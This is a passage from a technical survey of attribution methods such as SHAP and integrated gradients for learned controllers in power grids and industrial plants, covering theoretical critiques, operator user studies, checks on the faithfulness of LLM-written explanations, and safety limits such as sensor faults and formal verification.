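The most direct test is to apply the method to a controller whose rule the engineer wrote, so that the readings that determine its output are already known. The method has to be applied to the rule itself, not to a network trained to imitate it. Such a network may use other readings that carry the same information, and the answer known for the rule is then wrong for the network. The test by Higgs and colleagues on the Lorenz equations had this problem.

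Planted rules are usually simple, and attribution works best on simple rules. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers the terms of a linear or additive function, so a method that passes a test with such a rule may still fail on a policy network. The engineer also has to define the right answer for cases such as the two hot bearings. Either bearing alone would keep the pump at its current speed, so crediting each with 20 is a convention. Saying that each is sufficient and neither is necessary describes the rule at least as well.

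### When irrelevant inputs score highest

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, used fully known rules to criticize Shapley values themselves. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their main example has four on–off inputs. In plant terms, an alarm sounds if exactly one of three pressure switches has tripped, which suggests a faulty switch, and test mode is off. In the case being explained, no switch has tripped, test mode is off and the alarm is silent. The three untripped switches guarantee silence whether or not test mode is on, so test mode is irrelevant. Yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each switch.

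This happens because the calculation averages over all 16 combinations of the inputs. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16, and all 3 are among the 8 with test mode off. Turning test mode off makes an alarm more likely on average, so it gets a positive score even though there is no alarm to explain.

Marques-Silva and Huang treated all 16 combinations as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a plant. If each switch is independently tripped 1% of the time, and test mode is independently on 1% of the time, test mode scores 0.00015 and each switch scores −0.0098. The ranking is now sensible, though test mode is irrelevant and still doesn't score exactly zero.

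They also checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four on–off inputs. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one state, though this happened in no more than about 10% of all the states examined. In 1.9% of the rules, an irrelevant input had the largest score in at least one state. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of on–off inputs.

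In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva checked published decision trees for the same problem. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for a medical tree and 16.8% for one that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In five other classifiers built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%, again with all combinations equally likely.

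They also respond to the suggestion that a fixed baseline might solve the problem, reporting that their first experiments found even more misrankings with baselines. They answer the objection that relevance and Shapley values simply measure different things by saying they can't see what useful meaning a large score for an irrelevant input could have. The alarm example does suggest one such meaning, since test mode being off makes alarms more likely in general, but the score would mislead an operator who asks why the alarm is silent now.

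### What the scores leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit that applies to every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the current output and the baseline output. Second, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

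For example, a controller might have a single reading x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. If its output is 0 at the baseline and 10 now, the score has to be 10. The controller could be f(x) = 10x, or it could be a function that rises to 20 at x = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line, passing through 10 at x = 1. If the reading increases to 1.1, the output of the first rises to 11 and that of the second falls to 8. An operator who sees only the score of 10 can't tell which way the output will move.

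Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any state and for any pair of local behaviours. For whatever local behaviour and whatever score one picks, some controller has both. Any rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores therefore satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin flip achieves equality.

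The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes that the operator is asking about, which it nearly always does. It also requires the set of possible controllers to include piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent, so it doesn't apply if, for example, the engineer knows that the controller is linear. The theorem describes the worst case, so the scores could still be a good guide for the controllers that training usually produces.

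Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and on three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. The tasks included inferring from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

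The first of these tasks puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. The test treats a high positive score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output, which isn't true for a feature below its baseline. The controller that orders 1000(1 − V) of reactive power gives a voltage of 0.93 a score of +70, yet raising the voltage lowers the output. An operator who knows that 0.93 is low would interpret the score correctly. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, which would fit this explanation because no feature is then below its baseline. The theorem covers any way of interpreting the scores, so this problem doesn't affect it.

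Their alternative is to choose a specific question and run the model many times to answer it. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The check never flags an insensitive model and catches over 90% of sensitive ones. A small policy network can complete these runs in seconds. If an operator wants to know whether the controller would still switch on the capacitor bank with bus 17 at 0.95, an engineer can simulate that state, which is simpler and more reliable than interpreting an attribution score.

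Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what can be learned from the output alone. They start with all the functions the controller might be, keep those that match its current output, and then narrow these to the ones that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the slope and curvature are limited.

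This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, because an engineer can't tell from the gradient alone how small the changes must be. The gradient becomes much more useful if the engineer can guarantee a limit on how fast the controller's output changes, which is often desirable anyway. Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation can become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the current state.

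Correlated inputs make attribution difficult even for simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated features is enough to make accurate attribution to individual features impossible, and that attributing to groups instead avoids the problem. This supports scoring correlated sensors as a group.

### Replies to the critics

Some defenders accept much of this but dispute what follows from it. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post by the blogger mindfulmodeler, who has written a book on SHAP, argues that examples of misleading scores don't justify abandoning a method that helps more often than it harms. He points out that SHAP reproduces the coefficients of linear models and the curves of additive ones, and says that in his experience different methods usually give a coherent picture. But he concedes that it is hard to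 measure whether the methods do more good than harm. In a plant, one harmful case might also outweigh many helpful ones.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, which is a more useful way to think about the dispute. The average voltage on a feeder can be 1.00 per unit while one bus is at 0.93. The average is correct, but an operator shouldn't use it to look for low voltages. Similarly, a Shapley value can correctly summarize how the output differs from the baseline and still be a bad guide to what would happen next.

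The critics have also narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keep the Shapley formula but trace the problem to the usual choice of v(S), the value assigned to a set of known inputs. One alternative is to set v(S) to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the current output and to 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, each switch would then score ⅓ and test mode 0.

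This would suit a protection system with a few on–off signals. With 33 continuous voltages, proving that the values of some guarantee an action means reasoning about every possible combination of values for the rest, many of which are physically impossible. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge that such logical methods require heavy computation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still recommends them over SHAP for high-stakes uses.

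### Text that a language model adds

A language model that turns attribution scores into sentences can produce an unfaithful explanation even when the scores are faithful, because it can draw on the electrical engineering in its training data instead. When asked why a controller switched on a capacitor bank, it can answer that the bank supplies reactive power and raises a low voltage. This is true of capacitor banks, but it would sound just as plausible if the controller had responded to something other than low voltage.

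A simple test is to give the language model scores from a different state, or the right scores in shuffled order, and keep everything else the same. If the text still gives the same reasons, they didn't come from the scores. The texts in XRL-LLM would be good candidates for this test because their grades depended far more on background knowledge than on the attribution method.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested whether language models rely on memory by disguising a familiar environment. In Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a controller reads eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires engines to land a spacecraft. They collected 44 failed landings and asked three language models to explain each one from about the last 50 steps. They then repeated the test with every mention of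 Lunar Lander removed and the state representation reversed.

With the disguise, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but scored at least as well on the other measures, such as helpfulness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were partly relying on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data.

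The results fit that reading but don't establish it. The disguise also removed information, so even a model that read the data carefully might make more mistakes. The differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that the models may still have recognised the task. A stricter test would change the physics, for example by making the left engine push the wrong way, so that relying on memory and reading the data would give different answers. The three models date from September 2024 to August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

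The models were also given only the states, actions and rewards, not the policy or any attribution scores, so a correct answer explains why the spacecraft crashed but not why the policy fired a particular engine. The finding about style may be more worrying for an operator, because GPT-5's texts became less accurate but the grader rated them no less helpful or coherent.

### Language models as graders

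GPT-5 graded the explanations in that study, including its own, which it may have favoured. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable, but considers this only a plausibility check because nobody else repeated it.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on grading. Language models wrote explanations for two tasks, Lunar Lander and balancing a pole on a cart, using the state, the action, a description of the environment and integrated-gradients scores from the policy. People graded each explanation for soundness (whether its logic holds together) and fidelity (whether it matches the attribution scores).

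A single pass of step-by-step reasoning often contained errors. Having the model repeatedly criticise and revise its explanation raised soundness by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average for the larger models. Further training on example explanations raised soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52% for the smaller models. A language model's grades agreed closely with the human graders', with a weighted kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) and a rank correlation of 0.88.

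This evidence is much closer to the task than the evidence from text summaries that Jadhav and colleagues cited. It supports using a language model to check whether a text matches its attribution scores. But neither the people nor the grader checked those scores against the policy, so a text that accurately repeats a wrong attribution would get full marks for fidelity.

An ordinary program can do part of this check without a grader. If the language model also has to list the readings it relied on and the direction of each effect, the program can compare that list with the scores and reject any text that doesn't match. It can't catch a false claim about the physics, such as that bus 24 lies downstream of bus 17, unless it also has the correct network diagram.

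## What control-room operators do with attributions

Even a faithful attribution is useful only if operators understand it and make better decisions because of it. Few studies so far have involved people who could show whether operators do. The grinding-roll study collected informal comments from three experts, and XRL-LLM used a language model to grade its texts.

Much of the evidence from working operators comes from EXPLAIN, a European research project in which the automation company ABB and several plant owners built AI tools for process industries. The models in these studies forecast a quantity or flag unusual readings, and none controls a plant. The results show how operators interpret importance scores, but not how they would use scores that explained an action a controller was about to take.

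### A forecast at two Swedish plants

In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with fourteen control-room operators. Eight ran copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore by making them stick to air bubbles. The other six made paper pulp by cooking wood chips with chemicals in a tank called a digester. Cooking removes lignin, which binds the wood fibres together, and operators track the remaining lignin with a measure called Kappa.

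At each plant, a Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted the main process variable, which was copper recovery for flotation and Kappa for pulp. This type of neural network for time series calculates a weight for every input while making its forecast. The dashboard displayed these weights as a matrix of sensor importance, along with the forecast, a summary of past forecast accuracy, and charts of the sensor readings with the most important time steps marked.

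These weights come from inside the network and, unlike SHAP scores, involve no comparison with a baseline. They are also unsigned percentages, so a weight of 30% for a temperature doesn't show whether that temperature raised or lowered the forecast. Even a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the network multiplies it by a processed version of the reading that may be close to zero. The operators' difficulties therefore apply to importance displays in general, and signed scores might have reduced some of them.

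### Importance read as cause

The researchers asked each operator to look at one part of the dashboard at a time and describe aloud what it showed. Most did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly assumed that an important sensor was one that causes the forecast quantity to change, so they were puzzled that Kappa was an important input to its own forecast. This is normal in forecasting, because the current value is usually a good guide to the next one. But Kappa doesn't cause itself, so the matrix seemed wrong to them.

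This misreading could lead to bad decisions. Suppose the matrix ranks the temperature of the liquid leaving the digester first because that temperature reflects how the cooking went. An operator who mistakes it for a cause might try to change it, which would do nothing for pulp that has already cooked.

The misreading is also understandable because operators normally look for the sensor reading that explains why a process is drifting, and the matrix listed the same sensors they use for this. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on the project's studies, makes the more general point that importance scores often rest on correlations, while operators think about causes. Causal Shapley values are meant to narrow this gap.

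Operators also misjudged what the model could do. Most thought it adjusted the important features by itself to improve results. A few believed it could act on the plant directly, for example by changing the chemical dose in flotation or the H-factor in the digester, which combines cooking time and temperature into one number. Zhang and colleagues point out that these plants already have automatic functions that calculate and apply a dose, so the operators probably expected the new model to work the same way.

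An operator who thinks the model is already correcting Kappa may wait instead of stepping in. Zhang and colleagues also worry that operators would hold back feedback if they thought it could disturb the process. Operators would be right to believe that a learned controller can act, but they could still be wrong about which valves and pumps it moves. Displaying the scores alongside a list of the actuators it controls would be a simple precaution.

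Operators don't work with calendar variables such as the day of the month, and they couldn't see why the flotation model needed them. Several people also misread the accuracy display, taking the bands that summarised past forecast errors for the limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, operators generally did not use the bands to judge how far to trust a forecast.

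The matrix's one practical benefit was that it helped operators decide which sensors to check first. The dashboard had too many sensors for one screen, so to compare two, operators had to find the first, remember its value and scroll to the other. A ranked list shortens that search even for someone who misunderstands the ranking. But it leads operators to the readings the model uses, so if the model doesn't use a sensor that matters in a rare fault, such as the compressor's trip signal in the earlier example, that sensor will be near the bottom.

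Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities. Such disagreements are useful to designers because they can expose either a badly trained model or a relationship the operator has overlooked. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the operators or the model was right.

### Guessing a hidden forecast

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test of the same dashboard, called forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's hidden output from its explanation. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and left the rest of the dashboard visible. Each operator pointed to where the forecast would go and said how far the value would rise or fall.

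Only 4 of 13 operators used the importance scores and time-step marks to make their prediction. All four had shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The other nine predicted the process from the sensors they usually watch at work.

Brorsson and colleagues give the result as two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators, but only six pulp operators and eight flotation operators took part. Swapping the two labels would make the numbers possible, with one flotation operator missing. However, the paper also describes all eight flotation operators as struggling to find the right information during this test. The discrepancy doesn't matter much because the sample is so small that 4 of 13 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 61%.

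The result is also weaker evidence about the operators than it might seem. The weights have no sign, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the forecast would go up or down. The flotation dashboard left out sensors that the operators normally rely on, which the researchers discovered only after a series of follow-up questions. For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room, on a separate computer.

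Forward simulation is also a weak test of understanding when people can make the same prediction without the model. Suppose Kappa is heading for 33 and the model forecasts this correctly. An operator who reads the plant well but ignores the explanation will also say 33, and will appear to understand the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect. If the model wrongly forecasts 28 while the plant is heading for 33, only someone who understands the model would say 28. Brorsson and colleagues don't report how close the operators' predictions were, so the test shows what people used but not whether the explanation helped the four who used it.

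The nine operators who went back to their own sensors were arguably right to do so, because their job is to know where Kappa is going, not what a network predicts. Forward simulation would be a more natural task with a controller, because an operator who supervises one has good reason to anticipate its next action when deciding whether to step in.

### Similar past cases

*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, a 2025 follow-up by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, starts from how operators already solve problems. The researchers interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants during working shifts. When Kappa drifts, these operators plot the related variables in a single chart and look back up to eight hours for anything unusual. If nothing stands out, they search further back, sometimes a year, for a time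 when the variables behaved similarly, and check what worked then.

The new dashboard does that second search for them. The ideal Kappa in this plant is about 30, so the researchers set a target zone of 27 to 32. If the forecast leaves the zone, the dashboard searches the historical data for the five most similar cases in which Kappa stayed within the zone. The operator picks one and compares its readings with the current ones in the same chart. A bar chart next to it shows each sensor's importance in both cases.

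Five operators from one plant tried the dashboard in February 2024. Four said that the combination of past cases and importance scores best helped them understand why the model made its forecast. When asked what helped them find the right adjustment, three chose past cases alone and one chose both. According to the interviews, some operators relied mainly on the past cases, and nearly all used the comparison chart heavily.

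This split makes sense. A past case gives the operator an alternative that happened in the plant, along with what people did about it. But two cases can differ in dozens of readings, and importance scores may help narrow these to the ones that affected the forecast. The scores seem to help operators compare cases more than choose an action.

All five operators rated their understanding of the importance scores six out of seven. This looks like a big improvement on the earlier study, but the researchers introduced the interface before this test, whereas in the earlier one they asked operators to work out its meaning for themselves. A rating is also weak evidence of understanding, because someone who mistakes importance for cause may feel confident. A short introduction may still be all that many operators need. Researchers could easily test this by asking operators afterwards what would happen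 if they changed the top-ranked reading.

More seriously, the prototype had the wrong names for some sensors, both in the model and on the screen. The researchers noticed too late to fix this and told the operators to treat the dashboard as a mock-up. An operator who sees "chip temperature" at the top of the ranking can't judge whether that is reasonable if the name belongs to a different sensor. So the test is better evidence about which format operators like than about whether the explanations helped them diagnose problems.

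Past cases can mislead too. Suppose that operators raised the H-factor in a similar situation last March and Kappa returned to 30. The wood may also have been drier that week, and that may have caused most of the change. Operators in the study asked for such context, including the date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and any outside influences. They also found it hard to tell how similar a past case was. The search always returns five cases, even in an emergency unlike anything on record, so the dashboard should show how close each one is and warn the operator when none is close.

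### Trying out an action first

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) let pulp operators help design the interface. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and had three others evaluate the prototype. The researchers mainly wanted a way for operators to correct the model. In early designs, users would rate each forecast, but the operators expected to tire of this because only the AI would benefit.

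Operators instead wanted a forecast they could experiment with. In the final design, the operator drags a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor, onto the forecast chart and immediately sees a new forecast. They can also add something missing from the model's inputs, such as damp wood chips. These entries give the developers a record of what the operator thinks affects Kappa. One evaluator liked being able to test an adjustment because "today we guess a lot".

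An operator who changes one input and watches the forecast comes close to seeing directly what the output would be if that input were different, which an attribution shows only indirectly. But the forecast can be wrong. Operators tend to raise the H-factor when they expect Kappa to be too high, so a network trained on plant records may learn to associate a high H-factor with a high Kappa, even though longer or hotter cooking lowers Kappa. An operator who dragged the H-factor up would then see the forecast move the wrong way. Henkel and colleagues found this kind of error in their building model. Developers would have to check the direction of every response before letting operators plan with such a tool.

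The forecast also covers only 90 minutes, but Hashmati and colleagues note that an adjustment typically takes several hours to affect Kappa. Most of the effect of a new H-factor would therefore come after the chart ends. The evaluators worked with a clickable mock-up, so their approval applies to the idea and not to the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Where to send the field operator

German power-plant operators were much more positive about importance scores. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard built for a 900-megawatt coal-fired unit at Boxberg. The dashboard uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the plant's readings and then rebuilds them. Because the network was trained only on normal operation, it rebuilds unusual readings badly, and the total error serves as an anomaly score. Each sensor's contribution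 is its share of that error. If the total error is 10 and the motor current of a coal mill accounts for 6, that sensor contributes 60%.

Five operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). Among the explanations, the chart of sensor contributions scored highest, with a 4 from all five. They said it would help them decide where to send a field operator to inspect the equipment. Most also gave a 4 to a chart that compares a sensor's actual trend with the network's expected trend, because this comparison currently takes many manual steps.

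The contrast with the Swedish plants is probably due largely to what the scores measure. At Boxberg a high score marks a reading that differs from normal, which operators already look for in the plant. In Sweden a high score marked a reading that the network weighed heavily, even if the reading was normal. Dix and colleagues make the related point that their explanations give operators insight into the state of the process, beyond the model's reasoning.

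The evidence is still limited. The developers presented the dashboard to the whole group, then interviewed each operator for about 15 minutes. They did not measure whether anyone found a fault faster. The sensor with the largest error also may not be where the fault started. A blockage can disturb several readings downstream, and one bad reading can distort the compressed summary enough that the network reconstructs healthy readings badly too. A field operator sent to the top-ranked sensor could therefore go to the wrong machine. A timed exercise with planted faults would show how often this happens.

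All five agreed that the AI should alert them but never intervene by itself. They were also wary of a button for rejecting false alarms, because a colleague who always pressed it could teach the model to suppress real ones. A smaller request was for plain names instead of equipment codes, which a new field operator can't be expected to read at a glance. The developers added a decoder for the codes after the workshop.

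### Explanations that match what operators expect

If operators distrust explanations that clash with their knowledge, designers may be tempted to remove the parts that clash. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues propose a display that does this for nuclear operators. Their network diagnoses faults in a simulated pressurised-water reactor from 391 readings. They calculate each reading's relevance by passing scores back through the network's layers, as DeepSHAP does, and keep only the positive contributions. They then compare the result with a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant, discard any cause that doesn't fit, and mark the remaining components on a plant map.

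The map is much easier to read than 391 scores. But suppose the network diagnoses a feedwater leak mainly from an unrelated electrical reading, because the two were correlated in the training simulations. The filter would remove the electrical reading, and the explanation would look sensible even though the diagnosis was badly founded. The operator would lose the best available sign that the diagnosis was unreliable. Shin and colleagues have a good reason for filtering, since information that operators can't interpret may confuse them during an abnormal event. A compromise would be to keep the map and add a line such as "40% of the evidence doesn't fit this fault".

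The Swedish study raises the same issue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators can judge a forecast better, and trust the system more, when its explanation highlights the variables they consider essential, even if the model relies more on others. Such explanations would probably increase trust, but that trust would no longer depend on how the model works. The guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project advises developers to evaluate the model and its explanations separately, and warns that operators often don't distinguish between the two. Operators could therefore overrate a poor model with a convincing explanation or distrust a working model with a confusing one.

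### Does SHAP improve decisions?

None of these studies measured whether importance scores led to better decisions. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did, but its 159 participants were mostly students. They had to decide whether a classifier was right about the cases it had flagged, which resembles an operator deciding whether to take an alarm seriously.

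In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on five features. They answered each of ten cases twice, first with only the features and the model's confidence, and then with SHAP scores as well. They were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.346). According to a second statistical test, any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. Self-rated mental effort, measured in a separate round on a nine-point scale, was almost the same with SHAP (4.81) as without (4.74).

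People may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide some of the benefit. The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 57 participants one set of cases with SHAP scores and another set without. They judged predictions of school mathematics grades based on 13 features. SHAP scores again had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was very imprecise. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 80% with it. The evidence against a useful effect therefore comes almost entirely from the simpler task with five features.

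The scores did change what people paid attention to. Weerts and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to explain each answer and counted how many mentioned a particular feature. The table lists the five cases in which SHAP seemed to affect their reasoning.

| Feature | SHAP score | Mentions without SHAP | Mentions with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
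| Previous failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Absences (another case) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
| Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to features that people would otherwise overlook. The last row doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because paid maths classes had a score close to zero and people still mentioned them more often. Listing a feature in a chart may be enough to make people consider it. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, since the researchers looked closely only at words whose frequency differed by more than 20 percentage points.

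Operators at the Swedish plants similarly used the matrix to choose which sensors to look at. Directing attention could be more useful in a control room with hundreds of readings than in a task with 13. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort mainly when there are many features, and they planned to test this with a larger set. But a score from a badly trained model can just as easily draw an operator away from the reading that matters.

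### Workload, reliance and situation awareness

Decision support in general has a better record than attribution. In one simulated nuclear control room, graduate students acting as operators decided faster, made fewer errors and had a lower mental workload when they used a system that filtered out irrelevant symptoms and put critical alarms first. That result concerns the system's advice and how it organised information, so it doesn't show that importance scores would have the same effect.

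A tool that lowers workload during a normal shift could make emergencies harder to handle, because operators who do less of the work themselves may follow the plant less closely. As automation takes over more tasks, workload tends to fall, but so does the ability to respond quickly and accurately when something unusual happens. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next.

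In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the advice itself. Eleven experts, mostly instructors, and ten students in the last stage of training worked at an air traffic simulator in Toulouse. An optimiser proposed new routes for aircraft on conflicting courses. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes and instructions. In the other, they also saw a heat map of the alternatives the optimiser had tried. Green marked where an aircraft could safely fly, and red marked where it would come within seven nautical miles of another.

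The heat map shows how other actions would turn out instead of scoring the inputs, so it isn't a feature attribution. A controller can use it to check, for example, whether an aircraft could turn left when the optimiser suggests turning right. Operators often want to know this, and an optimiser can provide it with little extra computation because it has already examined many alternatives.

Recordings of brain activity indicated a significantly lower workload with the heat map, and participants were somewhat more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). The heat map made no significant difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work. But in the interviews, the experts preferred the version without it. They found the plain version simpler and closer to the tools they already use, and worried that the map would clutter the radar display and hide critical information. Students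 were more open to both versions.

The brain recordings and the experts' comments may both be right. Each condition produced data from only one scenario, after a warm-up. A display that helps with a single conflict could still be a nuisance over a shift with dozens of aircraft. Controllers suggested calling up such a tool on demand, or using the heat map only for training and planning, when there is more time. The power-plant operators at Boxberg likewise imagined opening their dashboard when an alert came in, since their screens are already full.

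The controllers also worried about relying too much on the AI and gradually losing their skill and vigilance. When its proposal differed from theirs, some, especially students, began to doubt their own solution. Whether that doubt is desirable or dangerous depends on whether the AI is right. Cartocci and colleagues measured brain activity and opinions but not decision quality, so their study can't show how often a controller gave up a better solution for a worse one.

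To find out whether attributions cause over-reliance, researchers would have to include bad recommendations on purpose and measure how often operators accept them, separately from good ones. Suppose operators accept 85% of good actions and 30% of bad ones without attributions, but 90% and 60% with them. A questionnaire would probably record an increase in trust, and overall acceptance would rise, but neither measure would show that operators were accepting twice as many bad actions.

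Researchers in neighbouring fields already run similar experiments. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant in two sessions, each with a different level of explanation, to study how uncertainty in the AI's diagnosis affects human decisions. Researchers could test grid or plant operators in the same way, showing them recommendations with and without attributions and making some of the recommendations wrong. They would also need to pause the simulation occasionally and ask operators what they expect to happen next, which is a common way to measure situation awareness. The Boxberg operators already train regularly on a power-plant simulator, so the equipment for such a test exists.

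## Limits in safety-critical control and what else assurance needs

Several safety problems remain even when attribution scores are correct and operators understand them. The simplest is that an emergency may be over before anyone can read the explanation.

### Too little time to read

Computing the scores is often quick enough. DeepSHAP needed about half a second per state on the simulated grid with 354 inputs, and the grinding-roll explanations took 8 to 38 seconds. Reading an explanation can easily take longer than computing it. At about 240 words a minute, an operator needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word explanation, and more time to check it against other displays.

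Load shedding and signal changes allow only a few seconds, too little time for an operator to review an attribution, so a faster attribution method wouldn't help. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to let a controller for these tasks act alone.

An overloaded power line leaves an operator more time, enough to read an explanation but perhaps not enough to work out an alternative to the recommended action. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest, led by the French grid operator RTE, for grid controllers. In the contest's simulator, a line disconnects automatically after about 15 minutes of overload. The organisers set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes, so that an operator could study the problem and make an informed decision, and counted a warning in the last 10 minutes as too late.

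### False readings

When a faulty sensor reports a low voltage that isn't there, as at bus 17 in the earlier example, the operator can at least see from its high score which sensor to check. The opposite fault is harder to notice. Suppose the true voltage is 0.93, but the sensor is stuck at 1.00, which is also the baseline. Bus 17 then gets a Shapley value of zero. The controller does nothing about the low voltage, and the operator can't identify the faulty sensor from the scores.

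Chen and colleagues think learned signal controllers need a strategy for handling uncertain and failed detectors before they are deployed. If a detector permanently reports a car on an empty side street, the controller could give that street green lights all day. Each explanation would correctly give the detector a high attribution score.

Finding such faults requires checking the readings separately, for example against the physics. Buses 16, 17 and 18 in the earlier example read 0.935, 0.930 and 0.925. If someone falsifies the middle reading as 0.990, the voltage appears to rise and then fall sharply along the line, which doesn't match the power flow. But an attacker who can change all three could add 0.06 to each. The differences between them would still be right, and all three voltages would look normal. To expose the attack, an engineer would need a measurement that the attacker doesn't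 control, such as one from the substation.

Marzari and colleagues warn that small changes in a neural network's inputs can make a policy choose an unsafe action, so an attacker may not need to change the readings by much. An attribution for the original state doesn't show how small a change would be enough.

### One sound reason is not a guarantee

A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Suppose an engineer reads the explanations for 500 of them, chosen at random, and finds a sound reason every time. At 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 0.6% of the decisions are unsound, or about 630 a year. If one decision in 10,000 is made during an emergency, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing none of them. The engineer can add emergencies to the sample, but only those that have happened or that someone has thought to simulate.

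Formal verification covers all the states in a given range instead of a sample. The engineer states a property that the controller must have, and a program either proves it or finds a state that breaks it. Here is an invented compressor controller with a hidden fault:

y = 60a + 30b − 300 · max(0, a + b − 1.8)

The output y is a percentage of capacity, and the pressure shortfall a and forecast demand b again range from 0 to 1. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the output is 72, and the Shapley values from a baseline of zero are 54 for a and 18 for b. An engineer would find nothing wrong with these values.

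Now suppose the plant needs an output of at least 45 whenever the shortfall is 0.8 or more. A verifier can split the problem into two cases:

1. If a + b is at most 1.8, the last term is zero. The lowest possible output is 48, at a = 0.8 and b = 0, so the property holds.
2. If a + b is more than 1.8, the formula becomes y = 540 − 240a − 270b. The lowest possible output is 30, at a = 1 and b = 1, so the property fails.

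The controller therefore cuts the air supply when the plant needs it most. The faulty region covers about 0.17% of all combinations of a and b, so a test of 500 random states would miss it about 42% of the time.

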